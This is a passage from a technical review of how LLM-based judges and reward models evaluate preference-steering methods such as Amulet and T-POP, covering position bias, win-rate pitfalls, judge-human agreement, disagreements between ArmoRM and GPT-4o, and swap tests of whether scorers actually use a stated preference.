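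The direction of position bias also varies, so a researcher can't correct for it by assuming that it always favours the first response. Most judges in the 2023 test favoured the first response, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite in two newer models on a set of text summaries. Among the pairs where order affected the verdict, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever response came second in both orders in 83% of cases, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 did so in 87%.

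How much this matters depends on the systems being compared. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for ranking systems as people would. If one system is much better than another, a few random verdicts on close pairs won't hide the difference. This is less reassuring for methods such as Amulet and T-POP, which steer the same underlying model with the same request, because their responses may often be close and the difference between the methods could be no larger than the effect of order.

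### What the opponent contributes

A win rate compares two systems, so it doesn't measure how well either one follows the preference. Suppose users ask for concise answers, and one system averages 170 words while its opponent averages 200. A judge might well prefer the shorter answers 62% of the time, even though few people would call 170 words concise. Another system might average 20 words against an opponent's 25 and also win 62% of the time.

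The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same result because it uses only the difference between two scores. A win rate of 62% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, however high or low both scores are. Zhang and colleagues report a win rate of 62.2% for Amulet over Linear Alignment, an earlier steering method, with Qwen2-7B as the main model. That is decent evidence that GPT-4o judged Amulet's responses to be better, but it doesn't show whether they were as creative or concise as the user asked.

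Weak opponents also hide the differences between methods, because every method beats them and the win rates bunch together near 100%. In the main T-POP results, each method's opponent is the original model with no preference in its prompt. T-POP wins 94.2% of the time on average across 36 combinations of model, dataset and preference. Qu and colleagues interpret a win rate above 90% as a sign that T-POP "consistently provides correct alignment and personalization". But in the same table, plain prompting, which only adds a sentence stating the preference, wins about 88.6% of the time on average. Telling the model what the user wants is therefore enough to achieve most of T-POP's success against this opponent.

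The Bradley–Terry formula can turn these two win rates into a rough forecast of how T-POP would do directly against plain prompting. A win rate of 94.2% puts T-POP 2.79 points above the unprompted model, and 88.6% puts plain prompting 2.05 points above it. The difference is 0.74, so T-POP should beat plain prompting about 68% of the time. That would be a real improvement, though well below T-POP's 94.2% win rate against the unprompted model.

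Forecasts like this assume that win rates are transitive, meaning that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, then X usually beats Z. They don't have to be. Here is how a perfectly consistent judge might rank three systems on three questions:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Question 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Question 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on questions 1 and 3, for a win rate of 67%. Y beats Z on questions 1 and 2, also for a win rate of 67%. From those two results, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that X beats Z 80% of the time, but Z beats X on questions 2 and 3, so X wins only 33%.

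Win rates can be non-transitive without any mistaken judgments, because systems can be good at different questions. One might write the best short factual answers, for example, and another the best short advice. Judges can add further inconsistencies, and Brocai and Becker list non-transitive preferences among the documented problems. Researchers who want to know whether T-POP beats plain prompting should therefore compare the two directly, since results against a shared opponent may suggest the wrong winner.

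### Agreement between judges and people

Much of the confidence in judges goes back to the agreement figures from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. These are the results for the first part of each question:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
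| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The better-known figure, 85%, supports the common claim that GPT-4 agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. It excludes the 36% of comparisons in which the human or GPT-4 declared a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. The figures that include ties support the same claim, but both rates of agreement are much lower.

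The choice of models also raised agreement between GPT-4 and people. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, and it is often easy to pick the better answer from such a pair. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. It is probably nearer 70% for two methods that steer the same 8-billion-parameter model.

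These figures are out of date, since they describe a 2023 version of GPT-4 and models that few people still use. More recent studies give lower figures. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compared GPT-4.1, the default judge of Arena-Hard v2, with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. GPT-4.1 and the voters picked the same winner 2,298 times and opposite winners 1,102 times, which is 68% agreement with ties left out. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had found 87% agreement between GPT-4 and Chatbot Arena voters. GPT-4.1 also called only 4.25% of the comparisons ties, and missed many of the ties that voters had declared.

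The 2023 study dropped verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, while the 2025 study showed each pair once in a random order and kept all the close calls. The older comparisons also included some very weak models. Because of these differences, we can't conclude from the results that GPT-4.1 is a worse judge than GPT-4. The 68% figure is almost the same as the 67.7% that GPT-4o scored on real users' choices in the PPE Preference benchmark, and is probably a fairer guide to how well a judge does on close pairs today.

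*Reliability without Validity* provides the broadest recent comparison. It reports agreement as kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

| Benchmark | Lowest of 21 judges | Highest of 21 judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.376 | 0.511 |
| RewardBench | 0.616 | 0.898 |
| JudgeBench | 0.271 | 0.875 |

With two equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.511 would mean about 76% agreement, so even the strongest judge on MT-Bench is well short of perfect agreement. MT-Bench also barely separates the 21 judges, with an average gap of 0.006 between one rank and the next. The same judges are very far apart on JudgeBench, so a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" means little unless it names the test.

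All of these studies concern which response is better overall. A judge that matches people's general taste quite well could still be poor at telling which of two answers is more uplifting, and a judge that is excellent at spotting the more concise answer could often disagree with people about quality. Agreement with the average voter also doesn't show how well a judge predicts what a particular user would choose.

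### When the judge changes

The T-POP paper tests how much a win rate depends on the judge. Qu and colleagues used GPT-4o both to provide the feedback that T-POP learns from and to judge the results, so they repeated part of the evaluation with two judges from other companies. They again compared T-POP with the unprompted model.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judged by Qwen3-235B |
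|---|---|---|---|
| T-POP | 97.4% | 98.2% | 90.9% |
| Amulet | 97.3% | 97.6% | 91.2% |
| Linear Alignment | 97.2% | 96.9% | 83.2% |
| Plain prompting | 97.0% | 73.4% | 81.4% |
| Beam search | 96.2% | 75.9% | 72.4% |

(Beam search keeps several candidate continuations as the model writes and picks the most probable. The paper's main results for what appears to be the same setting, concise answers from Llama-3.1-8B, give 96.2% for plain prompting and 97.0% for beam search, so the paper may have switched the two labels in one place.)

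Qu and colleagues point out that T-POP keeps a high win rate with every judge, which is fair evidence that it didn't just learn to score well with GPT-4o. But the gap between T-POP and adding one sentence to the prompt varies widely with the judge. With GPT-4o, it is 0.4 points, well within the sampling error. With DeepSeek-V3.2, T-POP is better by almost 25 points. With Qwen3-235B, the gap is 9.5 points, and Amulet is narrowly ahead of T-POP.

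The table can't show which judge is right. The judges may have disagreed because the added sentence changed many answers only slightly, so they had to choose between near-identical responses with no option to call a tie. Human readers could settle the matter, and when the stated preference is for concise answers, a word count would help a lot.

Zheng and colleagues expected pairwise results to change less than absolute scores if the judge changed. They may be right, but a drop from 97% to 73% is still a large change. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) is a preregistered study of whether comparisons hold up under judges from different providers.

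The judge sometimes changes even when researchers haven't chosen a new one, because companies update their models and eventually withdraw old versions. Zheng and colleagues warn that their example verdicts came from gpt-4-0314, a version of GPT-4, and might not be reproducible with later versions. Qu and colleagues identify their judge only as "openai/GPT-4o", without a version date, so someone who repeated the experiment could get a different model under the same name.

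After an update replaces the judge, a published win rate is still a correct record of what the old judge chose, but other researchers can no longer add comparable results. Suppose a 2025 paper reports that method X beat a baseline 62% of the time, and the judge is then withdrawn. A 2026 paper tests method Y against the same baseline with a newer judge and gets 66%. Y looks better by four points, but the newer judge might have given X 70%. Finding out requires running the new judge on X's original responses, which is possible only if somebody kept them.

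It is good practice to publish the responses along with the win rates, and to state the judge's exact version, the full prompt and the rule for ties. When the judge changes, every system in the table needs new verdicts, including those already judged. ArmoRM has an advantage here because its developers released the model, so anyone with a copy can produce the same scores years later. Judges with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, have the same advantage.

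## A published evaluation read closely: the Amulet experiments

Zhang and colleagues presented Amulet at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and cited both ArmoRM scores and GPT-4o win rates as evidence that it works. Qu and colleagues later used the same two measures for T-POP and concluded that they "jointly demonstrate" strong personalisation. The Amulet results are a good test of that reasoning because the two measures sometimes disagree and the paper prints some of the answers that were scored.

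### How Amulet steers a model

Amulet changes a model's word choices as the model writes, without any training. Before each new token, it computes the probability of every possible token with the question and the stated preference in the prompt (π₁), and again with the question alone (π_base). If adding the preference makes a token more likely, Amulet raises that token's probability further.

It does this in repeated rounds, starting from π₁. In round t, it calculates a value for each token a:

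u_t(a) = α(log π_t(a) − log π_base(a))

This is positive if the token is now more likely than it was without the preference. The new probability of each token is then proportional to

exp( [η(u_1(a) + … + u_t(a)) + ληt log π₁(a) + log π_t(a)] / (ληt + 1) )

α is the strength of the push, λ keeps the result close to π₁, and η controls how far each iteration can move from the previous one. Zhang and colleagues chose α = 2, λ = 2 and η = 10. With those values, the procedure amounts to multiplying the difference between log π₁ and log π_base by a number that grows with the number of iterations, T. The multiplier is about 4.5 at T = 20, 5.6 at T = 60 and 6.1 at T = 100.

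Suppose a user asks for a verbose answer and the next word can only be "carefully" or "meticulously". With invented starting probabilities, the formula gives these results:

| | Chance of "meticulously" |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 10% |
| Question and preference | 20% |
| Amulet, T = 2 | 35% |
| Amulet, T = 20 | 81% |
| Amulet, T = 60 | 91% |
| Amulet, T = 100 | 94% |

Stating the preference in the prompt doubled the chance of the fancier word, and Amulet made that word nearly certain. Linear Alignment, its main competitor, makes the same comparison with and without the preference but adjusts the probabilities only once. Amulet's extra rounds added little time in a timing test, where it took 113 milliseconds per token at T = 60, against 101 for Linear Alignment. Plain prompting took 21 milliseconds, but it used better-optimised code.

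Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the preference changes the model's probabilities. If the model refuses to answer with or without the preference, the method has no difference to amplify.

### The ArmoRM results

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters on four sets of questions: HelpSteer (1,236 questions), Truthful QA (811), UltraChat (3,845) and Personal (548). The main results cover 64 settings, each combining one model, one question set and one of four preferences: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting. An appendix covers another 64 with the preferences sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex.

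The main metric is ArmoRM's instruction-following objective, averaged over the questions in each set. Amulet had the highest average in 75% of the 64 main settings, Linear Alignment in 20%, beam search in 3% and plain prompting in 2%. Amulet came first in 57.8% of the appendix settings and in about two-thirds of all 128 settings.

The size of its lead depended heavily on the model. These are the averages over the four question sets for the models on which it did best and worst:

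| Model | Preference | Unmodified | Plain prompting | Linear Alignment | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Creative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| | Verbose | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| | Concise | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| | Uplifting | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-7B | Creative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| | Verbose | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| | Concise | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
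| | Uplifting | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Amulet came first in all 16 main settings with Llama-3.1-8B, mostly by a wide margin, and in nine of 16 with Qwen2-7B. With Qwen2-7B, its average score for "verbose" was slightly lower than that of the unmodified model, whose prompt included no preference.

The 75% figure weights narrow and large wins equally. Of Amulet's 48 first places, three are ties at the two decimal places shown in the table, including one setting where all five methods scored 0.30. Another seven are leads of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues don't give error margins, so it's hard to say how many of these small leads would recur in a second run. Sampling noise doesn't explain the large gains with Llama-3.1-8B, such as a rise from 0.33 to 0.56 over thousands of questions.

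### The unmodified model's score

The unmodified model gets only the question, so its answers shouldn't depend on which preference the researchers are testing. Yet its average score varies a lot from one preference to another:

| Preference | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Creative | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Sycophantic | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
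| Complex | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Uplifting | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Concise | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Pleasant | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Formal | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Even if Zhang and colleagues generated fresh answers for each preference, chance wouldn't put the preferences in nearly the same order for all four models. The most likely explanation is that they included the preference in the prompt they gave ArmoRM with each answer, but they don't describe the text that ArmoRM scored.

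If the inference is right, the scorer did receive the instruction, which removes a serious worry, since its score would otherwise mean little as a measure of instruction-following. The order of the preferences is also fairly sensible, because an ordinary chatbot answer is already quite formal and pleasant, and rarely creative. But a sentence asking for formality might raise the score of any answer, formal or not, and these averages can't rule that out.

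The table also shows why scores for different preferences aren't comparable. With Amulet, Llama-3.1-8B averages 0.56 for both "creative" and "formal", but it started from 0.33 for one and 0.48 for the other.

### Where the two metrics disagree

GPT-4o compared Amulet's answers with those of each of the other methods for the four main preferences, on every question set except UltraChat. On the Personal questions, it chose Amulet's answer more than 54% of the time for every combination of model, preference and competing method, apart from Llama-2-7B with "concise", which produced the 47% win rate discussed earlier.

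Some of Amulet's weak points show up in both metrics. With Llama-2-7B on the HelpSteer questions, Linear Alignment scored slightly higher than Amulet on ArmoRM for all four preferences. This was also the only combination of model and question set where GPT-4o chose Amulet's answers less than half the time on average (47.6%), though it still chose them more often than Linear Alignment's.

The ArmoRM scores and GPT-4o win rates differ on which preference Amulet handles worst. By ArmoRM score it is "verbose", where Amulet came first in only 50% of settings, compared with 75% for "concise". By GPT-4o win rate it is "concise", although Amulet still won 61.7% of comparisons with Linear Alignment on the Personal questions. Zhang and colleagues report the reversal but don't explain it.

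The ArmoRM and GPT-4o results differ partly because the ArmoRM percentages are shares of settings, while the GPT-4o percentages are shares of individual questions. Amulet does about equally badly on the two preferences when measured by its average ArmoRM lead over Linear Alignment across the 16 settings, which is 0.019 for "verbose" and 0.024 for "concise". The drop from 75% to 50% exaggerates this small difference.

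Counting doesn't explain everything, though. When Qwen2-7B answered the Personal questions with the "verbose" preference, Amulet's ArmoRM average was 0.28, the lowest of the five methods and below the unmodified model's 0.31. But GPT-4o chose Amulet's answers over each of the other methods' more than 54% of the time. A reader who saw only the ArmoRM averages would conclude that Amulet made the answers follow the preference less well, the opposite of what they would conclude from the win rates. Zhang and colleagues mention on their project page that Qwen2-7B did "relatively weakly" on ArmoRM, but they treat its better GPT-4o results as reassuring.

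A cap on response length may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues note that a token limit cut off some responses, but they don't give the limit. In the paper's one "verbose" example, a question about avoiding travel scams, all four answers stop mid-sentence. The unmodified model's answer stops after 95 words and the answer from plain prompting after 109. Amulet's answer, which should have been the most verbose, is the shortest at 76 words. Rare words usually take more tokens, so an ornate answer reaches the limit in fewer words. If this example is typical, no method could show verbosity through length, and the scorers could judge it only by style.

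The cap probably matters less for "concise", because short answers end before they reach it. That comparison may instead have been hard for GPT-4o because Linear Alignment's answers were already short, which left few differences to judge. The 21% tie rate in Amulet's weakest "concise" result fits that explanation.

But the cap can't account for the disagreement by itself. Both scorers presumably received the same shortened answers, so they must also have weighed the style differently. ArmoRM may have given Qwen2-7B's wordy answers low marks for saying little, while GPT-4o, comparing the two answers side by side, chose the wordier one. The judge's prompt warned against unnecessary details, which should have had the opposite effect. Rerunning the "verbose" tests with a much higher limit would show how much of the reversal the cap caused.

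### The sample answers

Zhang and colleagues print Llama-3.1-8B's answers to five questions. They chose the preferences concise, verbose and sycophantic because they thought readers could objectively tell good answers from bad ones. So there are no examples for "creative", the preference on which Amulet did best in the main results, and none from Qwen2-7B, where the metrics disagree most. The paper also doesn't give scores for individual answers, so readers can compare the examples only with averages.

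Amulet's "verbose" answer on travel scams is wordy. It calls travellers "peripatetic individuals", describes protecting their information as an "incessant and unwavelmable task" ("unwavelmable" isn't a word), and warns of scammers' "cunning machinations". The answer breaks off before giving any advice, whereas the unmodified model has already told the user to read government travel advisories and check that their passport is valid for six months after they return.

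A user who asked for verbosity probably wanted more explanation as well as longer words. ArmoRM's average score for this model, preference and question set still rose from 0.31 without steering to 0.41 with Amulet. Plain prompting averaged only 0.32, even though its answer in this example is also wordier than the unmodified one, with a long introduction before any advice. Linear Alignment averaged 0.36, but its printed answer in this example is identical to the one from plain prompting.

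One of the "concise" examples asks which language has the most speakers in the world without being an official language of the United States. Amulet's answer is one 21-word sentence naming Mandarin Chinese, with "over 1 billion" speakers. Linear Alignment's answer names Arabic in 29 words. The answer from plain prompting first names Mandarin, then changes to Hindi.

Amulet's answer is the shortest and most direct of these, though "Mandarin Chinese" alone would have been enough. Mandarin is a good answer today, but it was wrong when the model wrote it, because the United States had no federal official language until an executive order named English in March 2025, shortly after the paper came out. Before then, the literal answer was English, which has more speakers than Mandarin, and none of the four methods gave it.

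The instruction-following score might not reflect that kind of mistake. ArmoRM has a separate objective for truthfulness, which Zhang and colleagues didn't use. The GPT-4o prompt includes an instruction to consider whether a response answers the question, but it doesn't mention accuracy, and the judge returns only one verdict. If GPT-4o chose the Mandarin answer, the verdict wouldn't show whether it did so because the answer was short or because it judged the answer correct.

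The two "sycophantic" examples show a larger change in substance. When asked for the best mobile phone brand, the unmodified model responds that the choice depends on the user's needs and budget, then lists brands by price range. With Amulet, the model opens with the garbled greeting "Friend extraordinary individual such as yourself" and calls the Samsung Galaxy series "the paragon of mobile phone excellence". When asked how to look after a car battery, the model with Amulet praises the user at length and gives one tip before the cut-off, to check the terminals for corrosion, while the unmodified model gives three.

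These answers do what the user asked, if "sycophantic" means flattering. It can also mean agreeing with whatever the user believes, but neither question includes an opinion to agree with. ArmoRM's average on the Personal questions rose from 0.34 to 0.69 for this preference, the highest score in the paper. This is decent evidence that ArmoRM rewards conspicuous flattery when the prompt asks for it. The score doesn't measure how useful the advice was, and Zhang and colleagues report no GPT-4o win rates for "sycophantic".

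### How strong the evidence is

The evaluation has several strengths. Zhang and colleagues tested 128 settings and reported the results even where Amulet lost. They also tested four other models, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Amulet had the best ArmoRM score for all four main preferences on the two largest and for half of them on the two smallest. The paper includes the full judge prompt and sample answers, some with obvious flaws. The second metric and the samples make the problems above much easier to notice.

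In *REAR*, which presents another steering method, Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that this kind of alignment can't be verified. But the Amulet paper could at least have reported word counts for the "concise" and "verbose" preferences.

The results are good evidence that Amulet pushes Llama-3.1-8B's answers further in the requested direction than Linear Alignment does. Both metrics favour it, the ArmoRM gaps are large, and the change is easy to see in the samples. The case is weaker for Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, where the ArmoRM gaps are often tiny or negative and the claim rests mostly on GPT-4o's judgments. Even where the two scorers agree, they may not be independent evidence. The evaluation also had no human readers, so it is still unknown whether people who ask for a creative or verbose answer would prefer Amulet's.

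### Too many iterations

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steering iterations from 0 to 100 on the Personal questions and measured the results with both ArmoRM and GPT-4o. Both measures improved sharply up to 20 iterations. Most runs peaked between 40 and 80 iterations and then declined.

They attribute this to Amulet starting to overfit. The value u_t(a) only roughly approximates what the user wants, since it reflects how one sentence in the prompt changes the model's word choices. Optimising for it a little improves the answer, but too much exaggerates those changes at the expense of other qualities. This is a small case of overoptimisation, and "unwavelmable" may be a symptom.

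The mathematics fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues prove that the iterations converge on a final set of probabilities, but the proof requires η(1 + λ) to be less than 1, and their settings make it 30. At that value, the multiplier on the preference's effect keeps growing, though more and more slowly, so the steering keeps getting stronger until someone chooses to stop the iterations.

Zhang and colleagues chose the values of α, λ and η by comparing ArmoRM scores for Llama-3.1-8B on Truthful QA questions with the "creative" preference. That combination of model, dataset and preference is also one of the 64 main settings, and Llama-3.1-8B is the only model with which Amulet won all 16 settings. Tuning on Llama-3.1-8B may explain part of Amulet's advantage with that model. To measure how much, researchers would need to tune α, λ and η separately for each model, on questions excluded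 from the test.

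## Whether the scorer reads the preference at all

With Llama-3.1-8B, Amulet raised the average ArmoRM score for both "concise" and "verbose". These preferences are opposites, so a score that measured only general quality probably wouldn't rise for both. This is some evidence that the preference affects the score, but the answers changed along with the preference. A cleaner test would keep the answers fixed and change only the preference.

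Preference sensitivity is how much a scorer's output changes when the stated preference changes and the responses don't. The simplest way to measure it is a swap test. A researcher takes two responses to the same question and two preferences that favour different responses, has the scorer compare the responses under each preference, and checks whether the winner changes.

### What a swap test measures

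Suppose a reward model gives the two battery answers from earlier these invented scores:

| Stated preference | Short answer | Long guide | Short answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| "Be thorough" | 0.40 | 0.62 | −0.22 |

The guide wins both times, so the reward model fails the test. But the preference did have an effect, because the short answer's lead was 0.14 higher when the user asked for concision. The lead has one part that stays the same and one that depends on the preference:

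- m, the average of the two leads, is (−0.08 − 0.22) / 2 = −0.15
- s, half the difference between them, is (−0.08 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.07

One response's lead over the other is m + s under "be concise" and m − s under "be thorough", where m is its general advantage and s is the effect of the preference. The scorer correctly reverses its choice only if s is larger than the size of m. Here s is 0.07 and the size of m is 0.15, so the scorer picks the same response under both preferences. A scorer can therefore respond to a preference and still pick the wrong response if one response has a large enough general advantage.

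Scores can also change a lot without changing which answer scores higher. If "be thorough" lowered both answers' scores by 0.1, the gap between them would stay the same. So the differences between the unmodified model's ArmoRM averages in the Amulet results don't show that ArmoRM would rank two answers differently.

A swap test of a judge needs four verdicts per pair of responses, one for each order under each preference. Otherwise, position bias could produce a reversal unrelated to the preference.

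### High accuracy without sensitivity

Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with a stated preference and two responses. On 900 of them, the response that follows the preference is also the better one in general. A scorer that ignores the preference and always picks the generally better response will get 90% right. A swap test on pairs like these gives a very different picture:

| Scorer | Accuracy on the benchmark | Verdicts right in the swap test | Pairs with both verdicts right |
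|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the preference | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the preference, with random errors | 85% | 85% | 72% |

Someone who saw only the benchmark accuracy would choose the scorer that ignores preferences.

The share of pairs with both verdicts right is the most informative figure, but many papers report only the share of individual verdicts that are right. If that share is a, the share of pairs with both right lies between 2a − 1 and a. A scorer with 80% accuracy could reverse correctly on as few as 60% of pairs, which would happen if every error came from choosing the same response both times.

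Preference Bench has about 2,000 comparisons, each with a written criterion for the judge to apply. Pitis and colleagues found that Prometheus-2, a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreed with 95.1% of the labels when it saw the criterion and 95.0% when it didn't. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with 86.0% with the criterion and 85.4% without it. High accuracy on Preference Bench is therefore almost no evidence that a scorer uses the criterion.

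### Why training can produce an insensitive reward model

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, trace reward models' neglect of the prompt to the way developers usually train them. Training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, but it doesn't require that gap to depend on the prompt. If the chosen responses are mostly clearer and more accurate, a reward model can learn to score clarity and accuracy, largely regardless of what the user asked for.

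Mao and colleagues split a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends on the response alone, and a prompt-related part, which depends on the prompt and response together. A reward model can look perfect on its training pairs even if its scores come mostly from the prompt-free part. When they replaced the original prompts with others from the same data, the model's preferences could become badly wrong or even reversed.

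In the swap test, m is similar to a difference in prompt-free reward, but narrower, because only the preference changes, not the question. A large prompt-free reward makes the whole score a poor measure of preference-following, though it isn't necessarily a flaw, since most users want accurate answers whatever style they ask for.

### Tests with reversed preferences

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues published Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a dataset built for this kind of test. Each item, written by GPT-4 Turbo, has a prompt, two responses, and two contexts that favour different responses. The dataset has 10,167 items for training and 1,000 for testing. Each item gives two judgments, one per context, for a total of over 20,000.

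One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response discusses vitamin C and the origin of Hawaiian pizza, and the other discusses sales and supply chains. The "criteria" version of the context states what the response should cover, such as the topping's economic impact. The "scenarios" version describes the user's situation, here a student preparing for a business competition, and the scorer must infer what that student needs.

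Pitis and colleagues deliberately made the right answer easy to see once the context is known. In a small check of 100 items from each version, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. The scorers did less well:

| Scorer | No context | Criterion given | Scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B reward model | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM, 7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
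| Prometheus-2, 7B judge | 50.3% | 79.9% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B judge | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, judge | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

All of these scorers use the context to some extent, since their accuracy would otherwise have stayed near 50%. Most did well when given an explicit criterion, which is closer to a stated preference such as "be concise" than a scenario is. They did much worse when they had to infer the preference from a scenario.

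If the test counted both contexts for every pair, a reward model would score exactly 50% without context. The no-context figures aren't exactly 50%, so the accuracies probably cover one context per pair. If the choice of context was arbitrary, the earlier bounds still hold on average. These bounds imply that GPT-4 Turbo would reverse its verdict correctly on 80% to 90% of pairs with criteria and on 50% to 75% with scenarios.

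These results may also overstate how well the scorer responds to context. Each response suits one of the two contexts, so neither has much of a general advantage, and even a modest effect of the context can decide the winner. Another experiment in the same paper removed this balance.

### When the preference conflicts with quality

Pitis and colleagues took ordinary comparisons, in which one response was better, and added an instruction stating that the user wanted examples of bad responses and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A scorer that followed the instruction should pick the response it would normally reject. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the original labels, so lower is better when the instruction is present.

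| Scorer | Chatbot Arena, ordinary | Chatbot Arena, reversed goal | Preference Bench, ordinary | Preference Bench, reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1% | 71.9% | 88.8% | 46.7% |
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 64.8% | 89.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 72.7% | 69.8% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 85.4% | 30.9% |

If GPT-4 Turbo had reversed every verdict, its figures would have fallen to 28.0% and 14.6%. They fell more than halfway to those levels on both tests. The 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct barely changed its verdicts, and UltraRM changed few of them on Chatbot Arena. Pitis and colleagues say they were surprised that models "sometimes completely ignore additional context".

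They also tried a "nonsense" instruction, which asked for nonsensical responses and random ratings. Ideally, agreement with the original labels would fall to 50%. GPT-4 Turbo came very close, at 49.8% on Chatbot Arena and 49.3% on Preference Bench, while UltraRM stayed at 71.8% on Chatbot Arena. This experiment is harder to interpret, because Llama 3 Instruct 70B agreed with only 28.9% of the Preference Bench labels. It may have favoured the less sensible response, which is a reasonable way to apply the first half of the instruction.

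These results show that a large difference in general quality can outweigh an explicit instruction. That could easily happen with "be concise" when the more concise answer is also less informative. But the results don't show that a scorer will ignore "be concise", because real users rarely ask for bad answers and reward models have probably seen few such requests in training.

### A reward model trained on reversals

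Pitis and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples from the RPR training data and UltraFeedback, and called the result a context-aware reward model (CARM). With only seven billion parameters, it scored 98.5% on RPR criteria and 96.2% on scenarios, compared with 90.1% and 74.8% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Those test items came from the same process as the training data, so some of the advantage may not carry over to other data. Multifaceted Bench, a set of 918 comparisons based on another group's data, is a fairer test. CARM scored 78.7% on it, against 67.9% for Mistral RM and 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, which is a large improvement for a model of its size.

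CARM did worse than GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena when the goal was reversed, still agreeing with 51.8% of the labels compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 39.3%. When the comparisons came with a more ordinary context, which GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the two responses, CARM scored 78.1% and the original Mistral RM scored 79.3%. Training on reversals seems to make a reward model more sensitive to clear preferences without making it a better judge in general.

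### Newer scorers on a harder test

The models in those experiments are now old. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models and judges, many of them newer, on a similar task with four responses instead of two.

The questions came from existing benchmarks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each one, language models wrote four responses in styles that varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, each on a five-level scale. Any two styles had to differ by at least eight levels in total. Another language model was then given all four responses and wrote a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses.

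Each response is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to three others, so a scorer can't do well by favouring the best-written response. A scorer that ignored the prompt would get exactly 50% of the two-way comparisons right and pick the right one of the four responses 25% of the time.

Zhou and Li also had language models rephrase each prompt twice and measured how often a scorer ranked the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings.

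| Scorer | Two-way comparisons right | Best of four right | Same ranking for all three phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scorer that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
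| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The best scorers clearly use the prompt, but far from reliably. The Skywork model got 70.0% of two-way comparisons right, so it must have reversed its ranking correctly on between 40% and 70% of response pairs. A model from the same family led RewardBench 2, so a high rank on a test of general quality doesn't guarantee much sensitivity to stated preferences.

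The consistency figures in the last column mean little without the other two columns, because a scorer that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent. The accuracy figures for models that rated one response at a time are probably too low, because Zhou and Li count a tie as an error, and ties are common when a judge gives whole-number ratings.

RMGAP is harder than the criteria version of RPR, partly because many prompts suggest a style instead of naming it. Scorers would probably do better with a direct instruction such as "Be concise." The labels may also contain errors, since language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. Zhou and Li inspected 20% of the data by hand, but their main results don't include a human score, so it's unclear how close to 100% a careful reader would get.

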